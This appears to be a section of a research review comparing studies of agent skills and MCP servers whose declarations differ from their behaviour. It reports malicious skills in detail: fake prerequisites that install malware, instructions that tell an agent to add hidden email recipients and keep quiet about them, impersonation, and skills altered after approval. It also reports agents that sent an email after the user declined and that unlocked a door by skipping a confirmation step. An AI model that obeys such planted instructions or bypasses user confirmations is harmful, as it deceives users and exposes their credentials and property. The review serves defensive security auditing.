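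The evidence for some of the deviations is thin. Just over half (54.7%) come from skills that contain code, which an analyser can check. Another 28.7% are unfulfilled claims in text-only skills. In these, the model classified a capability as declared but never used in the instructions, and there was no code to check that classification against.

To check the extraction, Wu and colleagues had two people, one of them a co-author, independently review 150 deviations. Both reviewers reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported the claimed capability in 88% to 98% of those, depending on how one counts the twelve cases on which they disagreed. Two language models that had no part in the extraction reviewed a separate sample of 69 skills, mostly malicious ones. One upheld 74% of the capability claims and the other 49%.

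Even if the harsher results are right, a large majority of skills probably have a real mismatch, because deviating skills average more than five deviations each. This assumes the errors aren't concentrated in skills with only one or two deviations. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that mismatches are very common, though the exact percentage seems unreliable.

### How many deviations are malicious?

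Wu and colleagues next tried to separate careless deviations from malicious ones. They labelled 45.9% of the clustered deviations using fifteen fixed rules and used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify the rest, considering all of a skill's deviations together. They attributed 81.1% of the 163,754 classified deviations to oversight, such as poor documentation or leftover template text, and 18.9% to adversarial intent.

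The oversight figure includes 8,004 cases that the classifier found ambiguous, but leaving them out hardly changes the split (80.1% to 19.9%). Unfulfilled claims matter more, because they make up about 40% of the clustered deviations and count as innocent under one of the rules. Wu and colleagues indicate that most of the adversarial labels belong to undisclosed behaviour. If all of them do, about 31% of the undisclosed behaviour has an adversarial label. That figure is more relevant than the overall split to someone who has just discovered that a skill does something its author didn't mention.

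The share varies greatly by category:

| Category | Undisclosed behaviour labelled adversarial |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 96% |
| Credentials | 56% |
| Network | 37% |
| Process execution | 12% |
| File access | 10% |

The order is plausible, since programs constantly read files for ordinary reasons and few honest authors need to tell an agent to conceal its actions. But the classifier's rules partly determine the top two figures. Its first rule labels any capability in the instructions category as hijacking. The 96% therefore mostly reflects this labeling choice and is weak evidence of what the people who wrote those instructions intended.

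One similar rule assigns the label "credential theft" when a skill uses credentials and also makes an outbound network request. Many honest skills do both. A weather skill, for example, might read the user's access key for a weather service and send it to that service with each request. Wu and colleagues record what type of data leaves and by what route, but not where it goes, so they acknowledge that they can't distinguish a call to a skill's own service from a call to any other host. If the weather skill's developer forgot to mention the key, the classifier could label an ordinary login as theft. It isn't known how many such cases the 56% includes.

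The same uncertainty applies to whole skills. Wu and colleagues predict that 2,490 skills, or 5.0% of the registry, contain multi-stage attack chains. They checked each skill's intent labels for ten combinations, such as stealing data and then sending it out. That combination appeared in 1,587 skills. Another, taking control of the agent's instructions and then sending data out, appeared in 610, and some skills had both. All 2,490 are candidates for review, because the researchers didn't run them to confirm that the attacks work.

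Some breakdowns in Unit 42's blog post differ from those in the revised paper, whose figures are preferable. The post says the two patterns cover 88% of the chains, whereas the paper gives 70.5%. The higher figure seems to come from adding 1,587 and 610 without allowing for skills that match both patterns. The post also puts 72.5% of skills in the group that needs only better documentation, compared with 57.9% in the paper.

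The human reviewers checked whether the evidence supported a capability but did not check the intent labels, so the 18.9% and the 5.0% have no measured error rate. Ordinary logins would inflate these figures, while well-hidden attacks that escape the analysers would lower them. Wu and colleagues tested a malicious-skill detector built on the same comparison, but its results don't validate the labels in the registry scan.

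### Matching behaviours instead of capabilities

A fixed list makes skills easy to compare, but it loses detail. Suppose a skill's author writes that it exports JSON by default, but the code exports CSV. Both count as writing a file, so D and A are the same. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from August that can catch this kind of error.

A language model first separates the statements in a package that promise something from those that carry it out. This is harder than sorting by file type because SKILL.md often contains both. Each resulting record has a condition, an object, an effect and a location in the package. Code analysis and some controlled test runs add more records of what the skill does.

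The program then links related records, so that several steps can together match one short declaration. It looks for an implementation of each declared behaviour and a declaration of each implemented one. A mismatch can be a missing implementation, a missing declaration, or a conflict between the two, as with JSON and CSV.

This method might catch invoice-reader's failure on scans. The skill's author promised that it would handle "any PDF invoice", and a requirement that the PDF contain text would conflict with that. But the program would have to find the requirement in the code, which may be difficult if it is inside a PDF library. The method also can't establish how often the totals are right. It can test some claims of competence, but only those that reading the code or running it briefly can contradict.

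To test the program, Meng and colleagues assembled ClawHub's 500 most-downloaded skills and 133 packages from Skill-Inject, a set for studying attacks through skill files. Two reviewers annotated every skill, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 319 of the 633 inconsistent, including 259 of the 500 ClawHub skills (52%). Because people made these judgements, the 52% is perhaps the most trustworthy rate available for popular skills. The program agreed with the reviewers fairly well on which skills were inconsistent, with 87% precision and 89% recall. It was much worse at locating the specific problems, finding only 257 of the 442 the reviewers had marked.

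| Type of inconsistency | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared but not implemented | 218 | 49% |
| Declaration and implementation conflict | 183 | 41% |
| Implemented but not declared | 41 | 9% |

Undisclosed behaviour is rare in Meng and colleagues' study, although it made up 54% of the deviations in the OpenClaw scan. The samples differ, but the main reason is probably that the two methods treat ordinary steps differently. If an author promises to summarise a folder of invoices, Meng and colleagues can count reading the files as part of that promise. The OpenClaw scan's set comparison counts the same step as a deviation unless the analysis also finds file reading in the metadata.

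They also take more care over claims that a behaviour is missing. Their program reports one as missing only after it has searched everything relevant. When they switched this check off, reported problems rose from 858 to 5,792 and false alarms from 278 to 5,039. Wu and colleagues have no equivalent check, and their panel of models estimated that the extraction finds only about 65% to 70% of capabilities. Some of their 115,519 unfulfilled claims may therefore describe capabilities that the analysers missed.

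### What authors pre-approve and what their skills can do

The studies above treat free text as part of the declaration. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (October 2026) compared skills with `allowed-tools`, the one field that resembles a list of permissions. In July and August they scanned 6,309 listings, 2,362 from ClawHub and 3,947 from another marketplace, skillsmp.

A language model read every file in each package and inferred what the skill could do:

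| Capability | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Access credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

These figures describe what the skills could do. When the researchers had an agent run nearly all of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, it used a shell for only about 8% of them. A single run follows few of the possible paths through a program, so the share of skills that would ever use a shell probably lies between the potential and observed shares.

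Few authors declare what their skills can do in a form that software can check. Among the 6,061 listings with readable metadata, only 770 (12.7%) had anything in `allowed-tools`. Of those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it didn't need, and some did both. Only 22% matched the skill. Authors tended to leave out shell and network access and to list file reading unnecessarily. Pandey and colleagues had to exclude credentials and environment variables from this comparison because `allowed-tools` has no terms for them.

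Calling the 59% "understated" is slightly harsh, because the field only pre-approves tools and a careful author might omit the shell so that the agent asks before using it. Overstating is arguably worse, since it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Invoice-reader's author made both errors by listing the shell and omitting the network.

Skill authors used the field more often on ClawHub than on skillsmp (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of the lists on ClawHub left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

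Pandey and colleagues also judged 5.4% of the listings malicious or suspicious. The similarity to the 5.0% of skills with predicted attack chains in the OpenClaw scan means little, because one figure comes from a threshold on a model's threat score, the other comes from combinations of intent labels, and neither has a measured precision. The largest group in the 5.4% consists of tools openly intended for offensive security, which may do exactly what they declare.

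The results also call for caution because Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, builds the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. Repeat scans of 89 listings gave the same verdict 84% of the time. The sample also leaves out the most and least popular skills, and one publisher accounts for 266 of the listings.

### The same gap in MCP servers

Researchers have also looked for mismatches between code and documentation in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, analysed 10,240 servers in February. They used language models to list the features in each server's code and the features in its documentation, then measured how similar the two lists were.

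| Match between code and documentation | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,303 | 52% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 35% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 11% |
| Below 40% | 314 | 3% |

The headline figure of about 13% combines the bottom two rows. Counting every server that falls short of a full match would raise it to 48%. The percentage scale can also hide a serious omission in a large server. If a server has twenty features and its author fails to document one that deletes files, 95% of the features still match, and the server isn't counted in the 13%.

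The researchers ignored features that an author claims but doesn't provide, because they were interested in hidden behaviour. In one of their examples, the documentation for longport-mcp, a server for a financial trading service, omitted the functions for submitting and cancelling orders, so a user who relied on it might not expect the agent to be able to trade. However, the method compares code with documents such as the README, which the model doesn't necessarily receive. A tool missing from the README may still have an accurate name and description.

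Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared each tool's code with the name, input list and description that the model receives. They found mismatches in 1,907 (9.93%) of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. The most common type, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that promised something the code didn't do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data out, made up 24.8%.

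Another 2,170 tools had no description. Excluding them raises the mismatch rate to 11.20%. The researchers also checked some results by hand and found 8 mistakes among 200 reported mismatches and 5 among 200 tools that had passed. If those error rates held for the whole set, about 13% of the tools with descriptions would have a real mismatch.

35.00% of servers had at least one mismatched tool. This is much higher than the rate for individual tools because the average server had almost nine of them. If the mismatches had fallen at random on servers of equal size, about 60% of servers would have had at least one. The actual share is lower because 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches.

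The wording of the question also matters when a language model does the checking. Shi and colleagues asked their model whether each description was consistent with the code and, separately, whether it was inconsistent. Of the same 400 tools, 197 had inconsistent descriptions, but the model would flag about 97 with the first wording and about 250 with the second. In their final method, they ask both questions and have the model resolve any disagreement.

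### Why the rates are not interchangeable

| Study | Unit | Declaration | What counts as a mismatch | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Skill | All metadata | Any difference across 29 capabilities | 91.0% (or 80.0%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | Skill with a tool list | `allowed-tools` | A capability missing from the list | 59% |
| Meng and colleagues | Popular ClawHub skill | Promises anywhere in the package | A missing, undeclared or conflicting behaviour | 52% |
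| Li, Ma and colleagues | MCP server | Documentation | Less than 80% of features match | 13% |
| Shi and colleagues | MCP tool | Name, inputs and description | A difference in function or an undeclared side effect | 9.9% (35.0% of servers) |

The ninefold gap between skills and MCP tools in this table is a poor measure of their relative honesty. A skill is a whole package, so it is closer to a server than to a single tool, and the rate for servers is already three and a half times the rate for tools. The 59% also covers only skills whose authors filled in an optional field. The same 457 skills make up 7.5% of all listings with readable metadata.

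The methods would also disagree about invoice-reader. Suppose that its author published it in whatever format each study covers:

| Study | Reads environment variables | Sends data out | Lists the shell but never uses it | Fails on scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Counts | Counts | Counts | Not covered |
| Pandey and colleagues | No term for it | Counts | Counts | Not covered |
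| Meng and colleagues | Only as part of sending | Counts | Probably ignored | Could count |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Ignored | Ignored |
| Shi and colleagues | Only as part of sending | Counts | No such field | Could count |

All five methods could detect the undisclosed sending. But if the skill's author disclosed it and didn't fix the other problems, the skill might pass some checks and fail others. For a business that handles scanned invoices, the problem in the last column could be the most expensive, and three of the five methods don't check for it.

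The studies agree that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. About half of ClawHub's 500 most-downloaded skills were inconsistent. Among MCP servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 14% fell into the bottom two match levels, compared with 25% of those with a thousand stars or more. The more popular group had only 105 servers, however, and none of the 19 most popular had a match below 40%, so extreme mismatches may well be rarer among the most popular servers. Popular servers probably also do more, so their developers have more functions to describe and can more easily omit some.

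## What goes wrong when an honest declaration is mistaken?

Suppose the author of invoice-reader believed the description was accurate but had never tried the script on a scan. A user asks the agent to add up twelve invoices, one of them scanned. The script opens the scan and finds no text. If it stops with an error, the agent may notice, look at the page as an image and read the total itself. If the script records the missing total as zero, the agent reports a plausible sum that is too low, and the user has little reason to check it.

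An honest author's declaration can fail in other ways too:

| Failure | How it could happen with invoice-reader |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses the wrong skill | It picks invoice-reader for a folder of scans, although another installed skill can read them |
| A promised function is missing | The script can't read scans |
| Instructions and code conflict | SKILL.md tells the agent that totals are in euros, but the script returns cents |
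| The agent breaks a stated safety limit | SKILL.md requires confirmation before overwriting a file, but the agent overwrites last month's totals without asking |
| Documentation goes stale | An update renames one of the script's options, and SKILL.md still has the old name |

Registry scans show that mismatches between declarations and behaviour are common, but finding out how often they cause harm requires running the skills.

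### Choosing the wrong skill

Similar descriptions seem to be a major cause of wrong choices. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model chose correctly every time from up to 20 skills with distinct descriptions. Adding one competitor per skill, with a similar description but the wrong output, cut accuracy by 7% to 30%. Accuracy also fell with larger numbers of skills in a test reproduced in the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026). It was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills and 64% with 256.

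Agents may also overlook a suitable skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested agents with up to 30 installed skills and found that in most failures with the larger libraries, the agent loaded no skill. Agents rarely loaded the wrong skill, and mainly did so when descriptions were broad and overlapping. Such descriptions do occur. In an audit of 85 newly added skills that had won selection, *Skill++* (2026) found 18 whose descriptions claimed more than their instructions contained.

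A skill's description stays in the model's context, so it can affect a task even when the agent never loads the skill. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on office tasks. It examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about financial documents correctly without skills but failed with them. It attributed 14 of these failures to descriptions alone, based on an interpretation of the run records rather than a controlled test.

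Still, many failures happen after the agent has chosen a relevant skill. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two benchmarks with different skills or none. They attributed 125 failures to a skill because the model passed the same task without it or with a similar one. In 86 of the 125, the agent got a required part of the work wrong, left it out or never finished. For example, one task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent computed the plain ratio, so its values were 100 times too small.

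Only two of the 125 failures came from a skill that didn't apply to the task. That number is low partly because the researchers had filtered out public skills whose descriptions weren't similar to those of the benchmark's own skills. They collected failures to study their causes, so the 125 cases don't give a failure rate.

### Repairing one error at a time

The most direct evidence on mistaken declarations comes from an October study, *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first audited 575 skills, 488 from GitHub and 87 from SkillsBench, a benchmark described below. They used a program to look for places where two parts of a skill, or a skill and its environment, contradict each other. Two researchers reviewed the results, and a third settled disagreements.

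They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one. Of the inconsistencies, 434 were between documentation and code, 391 were between the skill and its environment, and 357 were between different parts of the documentation. The most common type, with 323 cases, was an unfulfilled claim like invoice-reader's.

For the second part of the study, they chose 49 inconsistencies from the GitHub skills and built a task around each one:

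1. They wrote a realistic request whose most direct solution would lead the agent to the error.
2. They made the input large enough that doing the work without the skill would be more expensive than using it.
3. They wrote automatic checks, and a reference solution to prove that the task was possible.
4. They made a repaired copy of the skill, changing as little as they could beyond the error itself.

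Three models attempted every task with no skill, with the original skill and with the repaired skill, three times each. The score is the fraction of checks passed.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no skill | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.689 |
| Score with the original skill | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
| Score with the repaired skill | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.893 |
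| Gain from repair | 0.136 | 0.085 | 0.023 |
| Tasks that went better after repair | 30 | 26 | 13 |
| Tasks with the same score | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Tasks that went worse | 9 | 14 | 6 |

Even with their errors, the original skills raised scores by 0.18 to 0.21, more than the repairs added, so a flawed skill was usually better than none. The study's design probably exaggerates this benefit, because it made working without a skill use a lot of each run's limited budget. Between 19% and 30% of the runs without a skill hit that limit.

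To explain why the gains differed, the researchers paired each run that used the original skill with one that used the repaired skill, giving 441 pairs. The agents read the skill in 97.1% of them, and the rate was at least 93% for every model. What they did afterwards varied much more:

| Response to the original skill | Haiku | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the error into failure | 30% | 24% | 12% |
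| Met the error but still passed the affected checks | 27% | 22% | 56% |
| Failed the affected checks with both versions | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| Anything else, including never reading the skill | 16% | 24% | 18% |

Unfulfilled claims were especially harmful. They accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent followed an error and failed, and Haiku followed them in half of its runs on tasks that contained them. When documentation and code openly contradicted each other, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases, possibly because they could compare the two versions. An agent that reads that a script handles "any PDF invoice" may see no sign of a problem until the script fails.

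Repairs could also make a skill perform worse. Among the 103 pairs in which both versions failed the affected checks, the repaired skill did worse in 28, by 0.38 on average. Changing one instruction can lead an agent to take a different approach that has its own problems.

### Does the harm depend on the model?

Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of errors in a skill is a poor guide to its risk, because the harm depends on whether the agent reaches an error during its work and on how the model responds.

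An agent does have to reach an error for it to cause this kind of harm. A business that never receives scanned invoices, for example, won't run into invoice-reader's limitation. But the experiment provides little evidence of how often agents reach errors in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks to lead agents to the errors. They acknowledge that the 97.1% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

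The experiment tests how models respond, but it includes only three. DeepSeek had the highest score without a skill and followed errors least often, which fits the idea that stronger models cope better. Haiku and Qwen fit it less well, because Haiku scored higher than Qwen without a skill but followed errors more often. The evidence for the idea therefore comes largely from DeepSeek's difference from the other two models.

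DeepSeek also had less room to improve because it had already scored 0.870 with the original skills. That explains only part of its small gain, since repair closed 18% of its remaining gap to a perfect score, compared with 53% for Haiku and 29% for Qwen.

With only 49 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. A sign test, which counts only how many tasks got better or worse, gives a rough check. If repair made no difference, a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur about 0.1% of the time for Haiku, 8% for Qwen and 17% for DeepSeek. The benefit is convincing for Haiku but less certain for the other two models.

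The researchers also point out that the models rank in the same order by gain from repair and by the number of times they failed by following an error. This is weaker support than it seems because the two measures overlap by definition. The researchers count a run as following the error only if an affected check fails with the original skill and passes with the repaired one. The order also depends on how they chose among duplicate runs. A method they rejected reduces Haiku's count from 44 to 34, one below Qwen's.

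None of the three models is among today's strongest. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test skills with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but reports no results yet. Stronger models may recover more often, but they are unlikely to be immune, since all 125 failures in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* involved Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. The same error can probably matter much more with one model than with another, but whether better models will make such errors unimportant is an open question.

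### Is undocumented behaviour harmless?

Fan and colleagues largely leave out one side of the claim-to-capability gap, undocumented capabilities, which they describe as "typically benign". Their program suppresses reports of them by default, so the fact that only two of the 1,182 inconsistencies are of this type doesn't show how common they are.

The choice makes sense for a study of task success. If invoice-reader's script can also export totals as a spreadsheet and the author forgot to mention it, an agent can't rely on that feature. The user misses something useful but still gets the right total.

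Security auditors have good reason to treat omissions from a declaration as the dangerous kind of mistake. Suppose invoice-reader's author added an off-the-shelf crash reporter without realising that it sends the computer's environment variables, including the user's access keys, to an outside host. The author meant no harm and every total is correct, so the skill would pass all of a benchmark's checks while leaking the keys. The user couldn't refuse the transfer because the declaration didn't mention it.

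Most undocumented behaviour may well be benign, but an auditor could still be right to check it first, because one leaked key can do far more harm than many missing features.

### Safety limits that fail in ordinary use

In *No Attack Required*, published in May, Li and colleagues tested whether agents follow the safety limits in a skill's instructions when nobody is attacking the agent. They selected 402 of the 13,433 skills on OpenClaw's marketplace on 7 March. Each had explicit safety limits, could change or send something, handled sensitive resources and included code that an agent could run.

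They used fuzzing, a method in which a program tries many varied inputs in search of one that causes a failure. Here the inputs were requests that a legitimate user might make. A language model first extracts the key parts of each guardrail, and ordinary code turns them into a forbidden path. For a rule about confirming deletions, the path looks like this:

```
source:    the user's request
sink:      a delete action
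gate:      a confirmation from the user
violation: a path from source to sink with no gate on it
```

The agent then carries out the request in a sandbox that simulates dangerous actions. The program records the agent's steps as a graph and searches it for the forbidden path. A request scores a third of a point if the source appears, another third if the sink also appears, and the last third if an ungated path connects them. The program uses these scores to help reword the next request, and might add urgency, make the user's consent vaguer or replace "delete" with "take care of". Each skill got up to 50 rounds, with three runs per request.

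The program found at least one violation in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%). The rate was 34.7% for communication skills, 34.3% for security and authentication skills, and between 19.3% and 32.3% in the other four domains.

In one case, a developer required confirmation before a smart-home skill could unlock a door. A script asked for confirmation by waiting for typed input, which isn't available when an agent runs it, and treated the missing answer as approval. The skill also contained a general command that could operate the lock without confirmation. The agent used that command, and the door would have opened.

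In another case, an agent using a Google Workspace skill asked for confirmation before sending an email. The simulated user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content", and the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the subject and body. The reply sounds to me like the language model refusing to play the user, but the agent should have stopped either way.

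In 46 of the 120 skills, a separate model rated every guardrail as well written. Common problems included undefined terms such as "critical action", rules that covered one command but not an equivalent one, and warnings that came after the steps they applied to.

The 29.9% figure is the share of skills for which a search of up to 150 runs per skill found a violation, not the chance that a given request will break a rule. The 402 skills make up only 3% of the marketplace, and the researchers picked them because they stated limits that could be tested. Every test used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the requests were pushy ("Fire alarm! Delete Draft v2 NOW!"), although real users do write such things.

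The count may be somewhat high. The program merges the records of three runs, which overstates what any single run did. It also checks for a few dangerous actions that no guardrail mentions, although Li and colleagues describe all 120 cases as breaches of declared limits. They reported previously unknown violations in 26 skills. Maintainers or the platform had confirmed three by the time they submitted the paper.

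### When documentation goes out of date

A declaration can also be accurate when the author publishes it and become false later. *SoK* (2026), an overview of research on agent skills, points out that a correctly built skill may fail as outside services, tools and data formats change, even if nobody edits the skill. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which studies skills tied to particular software projects, notes that such a failure may leave no error log to prompt a repair. For example, if an update to a PDF library changed the order of the text on a page, invoice-reader might start returning the subtotal instead of the total.

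Agents don't reliably notice that instructions are old. Most of the evidence comes from instruction files that developers keep in their own projects, but these work much like the text of a skill. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites experiments in which instructions were deliberately made to conflict with existing code, and agents followed the instructions. *Codified Context* (2026) describes two real incidents in one software project. In one, an outdated document led an agent to route a game's damage calculations through code that the developers had already replaced. The result looked correct, and the error was found only in testing.

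In Fan and colleagues' audit, 92 of the 1,022 inconsistencies in GitHub skills (9%) involved broken links, changed outside services or mismatched software versions. This is only a rough guide to how common the problem is. The true share of stale documentation is probably higher, because an old instruction that contradicts a newer one would be counted instead as a conflict within the documentation.

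### Testing a competence claim with and without the skill

The straightforward way to test a claim of competence is to compare an agent's results on the same tasks with and without the skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) does this for 87 tasks in eight domains. Automatic checks determine whether the agent has passed, and the instructions never name the skill to use. The researchers also reject skills that contain the answer to a particular task, since those would test only whether the agent can copy.

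The June 2026 revision reports results for 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, with three attempts per task under each condition. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate with skills, at 67.3%. The results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Scores from other papers may not be comparable, because the set of tasks has changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out.

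The benefit also depended on the skill. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Three of the combinations did 8 to 12 points worse when they wrote their own skills before starting than when they had no skill.

The 16.6 points aren't a good estimate for a skill that a user picks from a public registry. Experts supplied the skills for these tasks, and the reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions, which probably raised the average. Dong, Wei and colleagues call results with hand-picked skills an upper bound, because an agent in ordinary use must first find the right skill.

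The same test would work for invoice-reader. Here are invented results for 40 invoices with known totals:

| Invoices | Correct without the skill | Correct with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with text | 21 | 29 |
| 10 scanned | 7 | 2 |
| All 40 | 28 | 31 |

The skill improves the overall result but makes the agent much worse at reading scans, perhaps because the agent now relies on the script instead of looking at the page. Tank and Nama found similarly mixed results in 18 comparisons using skills written by language models. The skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. They ran each task only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Testing the claim that invoice-reader handles "any PDF invoice" would require including scans and reporting their results separately.

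## What goes wrong when a declaration is meant to deceive?

Suppose invoice-reader's author added the hidden data transfer on purpose. The description could stay the same, and the script would still return correct totals for most invoices while sending the user's access keys to the author. Correct totals would help the author, since users have less reason to investigate a skill that works.

A dishonest author writes the declaration to get the skill installed, then uses the agent's ambient authority for something else. In the cases documented so far, attackers have lied about what a skill does, what it needs, who published it, and whether it will stay the same.

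### False functions and false prerequisites

The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub that became public in early February 2026. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry, judged 341 malicious, and attributed 335 of those to ClawHavoc.

The skills looked like tools that OpenClaw users might want. About a third were supposedly for cryptocurrency, and others for summarising YouTube videos or keeping software up to date. The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed another program to install first, which was malware. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a program that could record their keystrokes.

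The lie works because declarations normally include prerequisites. Invoice-reader does need Python, so a new user won't be surprised to have to install something else. The malware is also outside the skill's folder, so someone who compares the description only with the scripts may find nothing wrong.

Koi used its report to launch a scanner, and the report gives no count of victims. Others have confirmed the campaign, though not the exact number of skills. The Hacker News reported that OpenSourceMalware had separately flagged it, and according to Unit 42, Trend Micro also found ClawHub skills that distributed Atomic Stealer. Unit 42's own agreement is weaker evidence because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, lists a Koi product among its own products.

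Six of the 341 skills didn't belong to the main campaign. Two of these appeared to perform the market searches they were described as doing, but a line hidden in the code gave the attacker control of the user's machine. The competence claim may well have been true, but the author deceived users by leaving out what else the code did.

At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub later added automatic scanning. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. In two of them, published on 17 May, the author used the same prerequisite trick to deliver different malware.

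Another of the five, money-radar, involved a subtler lie. Its publisher presented it as an adviser that compared banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The instructions told the agent to recommend products from the publisher's own list and always use the referral links, so that the publisher could earn money from the advice. The user gets biased advice from an agent they expect to be neutral, and the scheme requires no malware or stolen passwords.

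### Telling the agent to keep quiet

An attacker can also instruct the agent to help deceive the user. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe an email skill whose author told the agent to add a hidden recipient to messages, and not to ask for permission or mention the recipient in conversation. These instructions are in plain English in SKILL.md, so the attack depends on the user not reading the file.

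The researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills and found 632 security problems in them. About 84% of these problems were in SKILL.md, and less than 9% were in executable code. The skills mostly followed one of two strategies. In 110 of them, the author had the agent or user download and run outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. In 16, the author overrode the instructions without using outside code, and in another 8, the author did both.

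Not every malicious skill departs from its declaration. In 115 of the 157 (73%), two reviewers found behaviour they couldn't have inferred from the public documentation. A careful reader could apparently have predicted what the other 42 would do. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different set, where 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills combined a harmless cover story with a hidden payload.

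### Borrowed names

Skill formats do little to establish who published a skill, and attackers exploit this. ClawHavoc included 29 typosquatting skills, which had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool to catch users who mistyped it. In scope squatting, an attacker registers a publisher name that users would associate with a real company.

Taking down an imitation may not help for long. Snyk, another security company, reported that ClawHub flagged a fake Google skill after public warnings, but that clones often appeared within hours.

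The largest case of impersonation in Liu and colleagues' data involved one publisher whose 85 skills each imitated a different brand, across 15 industries including finance and healthcare. In all 85, the publisher used the same 26 lines of text to assure users that their credentials were never transmitted, but the skills installed code from an outside server. The publisher combined a false identity with a false authority claim, and the reassurance may have been more persuasive because it seemed to come from a known company.

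A publisher's name can also be genuine when a user checks it and later pass to someone else. Some marketplaces list skills stored on GitHub. If a developer changes their GitHub username, a stranger may be able to register the old one and put new files at the old address. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 listed skills that depended on seven repositories exposed to this kind of takeover. The most popular skill had 2,032 downloads.

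They reserved the usernames to prevent attacks and don't report that anyone had exploited the weakness. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies of skills.

### Skills that change after approval

Anyone who approves a skill also relies on an unstated promise that it will stay the same. In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how to break that promise. According to Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR published a skill that contained no malicious code but sent agents to an outside web page. After scanners from companies including Cisco and NVIDIA marked the skill safe, AIR changed the page.

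The new content was designed to be harmless and collected only users' email addresses. AIR, which had promoted the skill with an Instagram ad, says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Constantin doesn't cite independent confirmation of that number. The basic weakness exists whatever the true number is, because scanning a skill can't detect later changes to an outside page.

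Real attackers have used a similar approach. In August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes one campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers published harmless copies of real skills under similar names. After the copies gained users, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect access keys and database logins and send them to the attackers' servers.

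One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity stresses that this figure counts downloads, not victims. Someone could have downloaded a skill several times, or only while it was still clean. Zenity also made the announcement while launching its own scanning service. The best outside support is TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, which reports that Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills. The removals support the claim that the skills were malicious but don't show how many people they harmed. Users still have to delete installed copies themselves.

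On skills.sh, the attackers altered the skill's own files, so comparing them with a fingerprint of the approved version would reveal the change. That check could miss the attack in AIR's demonstration, where the folder could stay the same. The publisher of money-radar could also change its recommendations without changing the folder, because the agent fetched the list of recommended products from an outside site each time it used the skill.

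### Why do prevalence estimates differ so much?

Estimates of the share of published skills that are malicious differ by a factor of about 100. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first few weeks, which is the highest estimate. Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills are 0.16% of their sample.

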